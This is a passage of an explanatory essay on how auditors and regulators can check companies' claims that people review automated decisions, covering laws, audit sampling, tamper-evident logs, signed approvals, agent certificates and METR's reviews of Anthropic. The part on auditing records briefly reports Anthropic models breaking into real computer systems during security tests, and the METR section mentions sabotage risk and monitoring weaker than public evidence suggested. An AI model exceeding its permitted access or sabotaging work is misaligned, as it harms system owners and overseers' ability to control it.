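EU financial law also refers to human intervention, but firms are much less able to avoid its rules by having a person click to approve decisions. The law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer determines details of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, "with limited or no human intervention". A supplementary 2017 regulation treats intervention as limited or absent if the software makes decisions at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing orders. If a trader approves every order but software chooses when to send it, that is still algorithmic trading, and the firm must notify its regulator and be able to cancel all its orders at once.

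This means a firm gains almost nothing from a token approval. The drawback is that the category indicates little about supervision, because a firm can fall into it whether its traders study every order or have gone home. That may be sensible in a market where a fault can do damage within seconds, but an outsider couldn't use the label to estimate the share of orders that go unreviewed.

Wyoming's 2021 law on decentralised autonomous organisations, which are companies run partly by software on a blockchain, let a company declare itself "algorithmically managed" in its founding documents. If it didn't, the law presumed that its members managed it. A company didn't have to show that software made any particular fraction of its decisions. The state amended the law in 2022, and management now belongs to the members, or to the members together with the software. The legal description of a company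 that had declared itself algorithmically managed could therefore change even if its operations stayed the same.

Utah's pilot for AI prescriptions sets the amount of human review in advance. Since October 2026, an AI from the company Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions from a short list of creams and similar treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) in Becker's Hospital Review.

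If each patient gets one prescription, the unreviewed share can be read from the schedule:

| Patients so far | Unreviewed share, all prescriptions to date | Unreviewed share, latest prescription |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 500 | 80% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 100% |

The unreviewed share jumps from 0% to 100% at the 101st patient, although a physician still looks at every decision for the next 400. That share alone would give a poor picture of the oversight, because a physician who finds a bad prescription a few days later can still contact the patient and correct the AI, which will often be soon enough for an acne cream.

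The schedule is easy to audit, since an inspector only has to count patients and look for the approvals. It doesn't establish how well the physician reviews prescriptions or how safe the AI is. Even if the physician would catch every mistake and found none in the first 100 prescriptions, the error rate could still be up to 3% by the rule of three. A company could also take its simplest patients first. The short list of treatments limits how much that would distort the result here, but it could matter in a pilot with riskier drugs.

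### How much a declared status is worth

Most of these rules reward the same kind of description:

| Rule | What the operator gains by saying | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person made the decision | The restriction doesn't apply |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | A person was meaningfully involved | No need for the safeguards |
| California's privacy rules | A qualified person reviewed the output | The rules on automated decisions don't apply |
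| California's dismissal law | The system was one factor among several | No duty to corroborate |
| New York City's hiring law | The tool's score wasn't the main criterion | No bias audit |
| US autodialler law before 2021 | A person launched each call | No need for consent |

A company's claim that people are in charge is therefore weak evidence when the company makes it to stay outside one of these rules. The opposite claim deserves more trust. For example, a UK lender that calls its own refusals solely automated takes on duties it could have tried to avoid, so it has little reason to say so unless it is true. The audience also matters, because the same lender might exaggerate its automation to investors, as Nate allegedly did and Presto did.

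A legal status is also too coarse to replace a measurement. It puts a process into one of two groups, but the share of decisions that people review can be anything from none to all, and can differ between the people accepted and the people refused. The status may also stay the same after the practice changes. Reviewers who met California's three conditions in January may be approving each decision in three seconds by June, without the company having to change its paperwork.

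There is still a good case for simple declarations, because measurement is expensive and some of it is out of reach for small firms. Testing reviewers with hundreds of planted errors makes no sense for a landlord who refuses 20 tenants a year. The ICO estimates that just reading its updated guidance will cost each organisation £111, or about £4.9 million across the 44,000 businesses it thinks are affected. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the dismissal law partly over compliance costs.

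Businesses also value knowing in advance which rules apply to them. About half of the UK organisations that use automated decisions named a lack of regulatory clarity as a challenge, according to the ICO's assessment. A test that depends on how attentively someone read a file can't provide that clarity, which is much the same problem the Supreme Court declined to take on. A declaration is easy to make, has a date and names someone who can be held to it. A regulator may also find it easier to prove that a declaration was false than that human involvement wasn't "meaningful".

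These advantages justify using declarations to decide who owes which duties, but they don't make declarations good evidence of what happens in practice. It would be reasonable to accept a small firm's word about occasional decisions, but to require figures from a company that makes thousands of serious decisions a month and avoids a duty by saying that people make them.

Legislators can also make it matter less whether an operation is described as having a human involved. In Illinois, amendments in force since January 2026 require employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and prohibit discriminatory uses (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). These duties apply whenever an employer uses AI in such decisions, so an employer gains little by adding a person who only clicks to approve them. By contrast, *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes an independent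 register of AI agents and defines an agent as a system that acts "without a human approving each action". If a legislature copied that definition, a company could take its agents off the register by hiring someone to approve everything they did.

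## Checking a company's claim about human involvement

Suppose the shop tells its bank that a person approves every refund before the money goes out. An auditor with access to the right records can check this claim in six steps. The easiest checks come early and can make some of the harder ones unnecessary.

### From a claim to a figure

1. **Fix the claim and its unit.** The shop and the auditor agree in writing that the unit is one refund, the period is September, and a nominal review is enough. The claim doesn't cover refused refunds, so the auditor's report should mention that nobody checked those.
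2. **List every channel through which people can act.** The auditor starts with the accounts that can issue, change or stop a refund. These include administrators who can edit the database and suppliers' support staff, as well as any script or timeout that can approve a refund without a person.
3. **Obtain records that the shop can't quietly alter.** The bank's own list shows 12,000 refunds in September. The shop's log contains 11,700 approvals, so at least 300 refunds went out without one.
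4. **Sample decisions and trace them.** The auditor picks 300 approved refunds at random and follows each from the customer's message to the payment. In six cases the approval came after the payment, and in nine it came from the account of a clerk who was on holiday. That is 5% of the sample.
5. **Reconcile the result with payroll and contractor hours.** The clerks spent 195 hours on refunds in September, or one minute per approval. If opening the photograph and the order takes two minutes, they can have examined at most half of the refunds they approved.
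6. **Test the reviewers.** The auditor plants known errors among real refunds and measures how many the clerks catch.

The third step alone disproves the claim, but an estimate of the unreviewed share is more useful to the bank. If the sample is typical, about 585 of the 11,700 approvals don't count as reviews. Adding the 300 missing approvals brings the unreviewed share to 7.4%, or between about 5% and 10% after allowing for sampling error. If only substantive review counts, the share is at least 51%.

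Payroll records can reveal that a company has overstated or understated human involvement. Too few paid hours for the number of cases approved suggest that people approved cases without reading them. If contractors were paid for hours that the recorded approvals don't account for, they may have been doing work the company didn't disclose.

The third step is also harder than it looks because records can be incomplete even when nobody is hiding anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while assembling records for METR, staff discovered a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search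 to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. An auditor should therefore ask how a company found the records it hands over, and check their number against a source the company doesn't control.

### Evidence for three common claims

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | How that evidence could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| "No human intervention" | A random sample with no trace of human work in rosters, messages or invoices; a service that keeps running when the auditor suspends all staff accounts without warning | A supplier's workers may not appear in the company's records; an hour without staff may include no difficult cases |
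| "A person approves every payment" | The bank's list of payments, matched to earlier approvals by people who were at work | People may approve without reading, or lend each other their accounts; refusals fall outside the claim |
| "People review 5% of cases" | An independent count of all cases, and a check of the cases that the company lists as reviewed | The reviews may come after the decisions; the company may choose easy cases; none of the 5% may be refusals |

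The claim that no human intervened is the hardest to support because the auditor has to look for interventions that shouldn't be there. A single unapproved payment disproves the claim that a person approves every payment.

An auditor can check the 5% claim more efficiently by sampling from the company's list of reviewed cases than by sampling from all cases. A sample of 300 from all cases should include about 15 reviewed ones, and finding exactly 15 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 8%. If the company instead lists 5,000 reviews out of 100,000 cases, and the auditor checks 300 of them at random and finds that all are real, the auditor can be 95% confident that at least 99% of the list is real. The true rate is then at least 4.95%, if the count of 100,000 is right.

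### How a tamper-evident log works

An ordinary log is weak evidence because whoever runs the database can edit it. A tamper-evident log lets an outsider detect edits, though it doesn't prevent them. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short code called a digest. The same text always gives the same digest, but changing even one character gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly construct a different text with the same digest.

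1. The software writes a record, such as "refund 4471, $80, approved by clerk 12 at 10:03", and computes its digest.
2. For each later record, it computes a digest from the new record joined to the previous digest: hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ recordᵢ). Each digest therefore depends on every record before it.
3. Every evening, it sends the latest digest to the auditor.
4. Months later, the auditor recomputes the chain from the shop's records. If the result matches the digest from that evening, nobody has since changed, removed or reordered any record up to that point.

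If a manager later changes $80 to $800, the digest of that record and every digest after it will change. The manager could recompute the whole chain, but couldn't change the copy the auditor already holds.

The shop can still rewrite the day's records until the evening, so sending a digest every minute would be safer. It could also keep two different logs and show one to the auditor and the other to a regulator, unless it publishes its digests where both can see them. The chain doesn't protect against records that were false from the start or never written, so the auditor still needs the bank's list to find those.

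### What a signed approval proves

A digital signature can tie an approval to a particular clerk and a particular case:

1. Each clerk gets a private key, which stays inside a card or phone, and the shop gives the matching public key to the auditor.
2. When a refund needs approval, the software computes a digest of the whole case file, including the amount, the photograph and the order record.
3. The clerk enters a PIN, and the card signs the digest together with the decision.
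4. The payment system uses the public key to check the signature, and refuses to pay without a valid one.
5. The signature goes into the tamper-evident log.

If anyone changes the amount after the approval, the signature no longer matches and the payment fails. This is much stronger evidence than a log entry marked "approved", because the payment depends on the approval. The signature protects only payments sent this way, so the auditor needs a list of every other way to send money.

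A signature shows that a credential was used, but not that anyone read the case or that the credential's owner was even in the room. A clerk can leave a signing card in its reader with the PIN entered while a script requests signatures all night. Requiring a touch for every signature would stop the script, but not a clerk who touches the card 400 times without looking at the screen. The screen may also have displayed only "Refund $80?" while the card signed a digest of the full file, including a photograph the clerk had never seen.

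### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logs and human oversight only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. The shop's refund agent is almost certainly not a high-risk system.

A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Its provider and the organisation using it must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, avoid over-relying on it, override its output and stop it. The organisation using it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

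EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

Even then, the logs may not settle a dispute over human involvement. The Act requires logs to identify the people who verified a result only for systems that recognise people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. For those systems, at least two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. A recruitment tool's log could comply without recording whether the recruiter opened an application. The rules also don't require logs to show whether they have been altered, and if an applicant complains after seven months, the employer may have lawfully deleted the log.

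### Certificates for agents

Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose autonomy certificates in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. A certificate would state the highest level, from L1 to L5, at which an agent may operate with a given set of tools and in a given environment. A government agency, a non-profit such as METR or a private company could issue the certificates.

The developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent operates at a particular level of autonomy and no higher. The issuer would then run its own private tests. Feng, McDonald and Zhang suggest using their assisted evaluation, which measures the least human help an agent needs to reach a chosen success rate. If the agent passed, the issuer would grant a certificate that other developers and agents could read. Otherwise, the developer would have to revise the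 agent or the case.

The certificate would have no fixed term, but it would lapse when the agent's technical specification or its environment changed, for example if the developer gave it a tool for editing databases. The developer would then have to have the agent certified again, although a minor change could get a faster review. Companies update their models so often that many certificates would probably not last long.

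A certificate would be useful evidence that an agent is built to ask for approval, but much weaker evidence that a person answers, because the test covers the agent and not the shop. If the shop dismissed half of its clerks and the rest began approving everything unread, the agent's specification wouldn't change and the certificate would remain valid. A certificate also sets only an upper limit on autonomy, so it can't expose hidden labour. Nate could have held an L5 certificate for a real agent while contractors in the Philippines placed the orders.

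Blycha and colleagues propose a credential that software checks every time an agent acts. Under their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), an independent registry would list each agent as a legal object tied to an identified person or company. Machine-readable legal instruments, cryptographically attached to the agent, would set out its authority. The software would check each act against these instruments and the law in force at that moment. Revoking the agent's authority would work as a legal kill switch.

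If the refund agent tried to pay out $8,000, its certificate would indicate whether it had been built to ask first, while AULA could block the payment or identify who was legally responsible for it. Blycha and colleagues argue that existing technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and had permission to act, but not who is accountable for it.

AULA would also record each act, which would help an auditor. But a payment that passes its automatic checks has had no human review, however good the rules are. The proposal is at an early stage, and Blycha and colleagues list a formal threat model and empirical validation among the open questions.

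Both schemes would depend on other organisations recognising the credential. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that when agents from different organisations interact, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can reach. They list standards for agent identity as part of the missing infrastructure. An auditor at the shop would have the same difficulty if a supplier's agent made part of each refund decision.

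### What outside reviewers have achieved at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are among the most detailed outside checks of an AI company so far. They cover risk and the pace of research and were not designed to measure what share of the agents' decisions people review, but they show how much an outsider can learn with different kinds of access.

For its March 2026 review, METR (2026) worked from an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR's later *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the risk report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low.

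Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* with access only to the internal version of one report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. They tended to agree that the risk was low, but examples missing from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

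The assessment of AI's effect on Anthropic's research went much further. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

Anthropic used its right to remove non-public information to redact most of METR's key evidence, and said the redactions were aimed at information that "could accelerate other AI developers". In return, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know where the gaps are, but can't judge whether the missing evidence supports the conclusion. Pistillo and colleagues add that a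 planned check of how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was dropped midway through the assessment.

Private access also let METR identify a public statement that was accurate but unhelpful. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. Using the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An auditor who checked only whether the public statement was true might have passed it. A company could word a claim about human involvement just as carefully, since "people review fewer than half of our decisions" would be true even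 if people reviewed none.

In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

### Evaluators inside the company

By mid-October 2026, while METR was still working on the research assessment, Anthropic had begun to give evaluators more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, work with SecureBio and Accenture, and early talks with other organisations. Anthropic wants evaluators to be expert in testing advanced models and to be independent, which includes owning no shares in the company they evaluate. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that six METR staff get company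 hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access as Anthropic's risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

Unlike a visiting evaluator, an embedded one could plant errors without warning or watch how engineers approve agents' work in an ordinary week. Staff might also stop changing their behaviour for someone who is there every day.

But the arrangement is voluntary, and an evaluator who wants to keep its access has a reason to avoid upsetting the company. METR's critical findings suggest that this hasn't silenced it so far. It also helps that METR relies on donations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Outsiders have few alternatives. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that public evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases"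 from companies. Pistillo and colleagues doubt that voluntary arrangements will be enough in the long run.

### The cost of checking

A full audit takes a lot of work. METR's eleven weeks come to about 1,100 hours. But a claim about refunds is much narrower than a claim about the pace of AI research. If tracing one refund takes 20 minutes, a sample of 300 takes 100 hours, and the sample doesn't need to grow with the company. Software can do most of the work of matching the bank's list to the approval log.

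Even 100 hours is too much for a small firm to pay for every year. A regulator could instead accept small firms' declarations, require them to keep their records and audit a few firms at random. This works only if the penalties are large enough. Suppose a false claim saves a firm $10,000 a year, and the regulator audits 2% of firms. Even if an audit always exposes a false claim, the penalty has to exceed $500,000 before lying costs more than it saves on average. Few regulators would fine a small firm that much, so a regulator would have to audit more firms or concentrate on those whose decisions can do the most harm.

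### Trade secrets

When companies fear exposing trade secrets, the usual answer is confidential disclosure, in which an auditor can see everything and publish only the result. METR (2026) sorts such information into six levels of confidentiality and describes how it protects it. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to report sensitive information directly to governments.

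The drawback is that the public has to trust the auditor. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. She also points out that AI companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or disprove.

Her objection is strong for catastrophic risk, where experts can see the same evidence and disagree. It is weaker for a claim such as "a person approves every payment", because the auditor can publish the definition, the sample size and the number of failures while keeping each case confidential. Someone who distrusts the result can then ask for a second auditor to repeat the test. Revealing that 15 of 300 approvals failed would hurt the shop's reputation for honesty but do it little other harm.

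### The privacy of monitored workers

Checking whether people read what they approve requires collecting data about them, which an employer could use to punish slow workers. Punishing them would also make the data unreliable, because clerks who know that the software times them can open a photograph and wait without looking at it.

Sampling limits the intrusion on workers, because an auditor who examines 300 approvals doesn't need to record anyone's screen continuously or count keystrokes, which are a poor guide to attention. Signed approvals can carry a number instead of a name, with the auditor or a trade union keeping the list that matches numbers to names. Without that list, the auditor couldn't have discovered that a clerk's account was approving refunds while the clerk was on holiday.

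Results from planted errors are best reported for the whole team. If ten clerks share 40 planted errors, each gets about four. A clerk who normally catches half of all errors has a one in 16 chance of missing all four, and the same chance of catching all four. Ranking clerks on those results would be unfair and nearly useless. A team figure could hide one person who approves everything without reading it, so the auditor may need to test individuals too, but only with enough planted errors per person to tell carelessness from bad luck.
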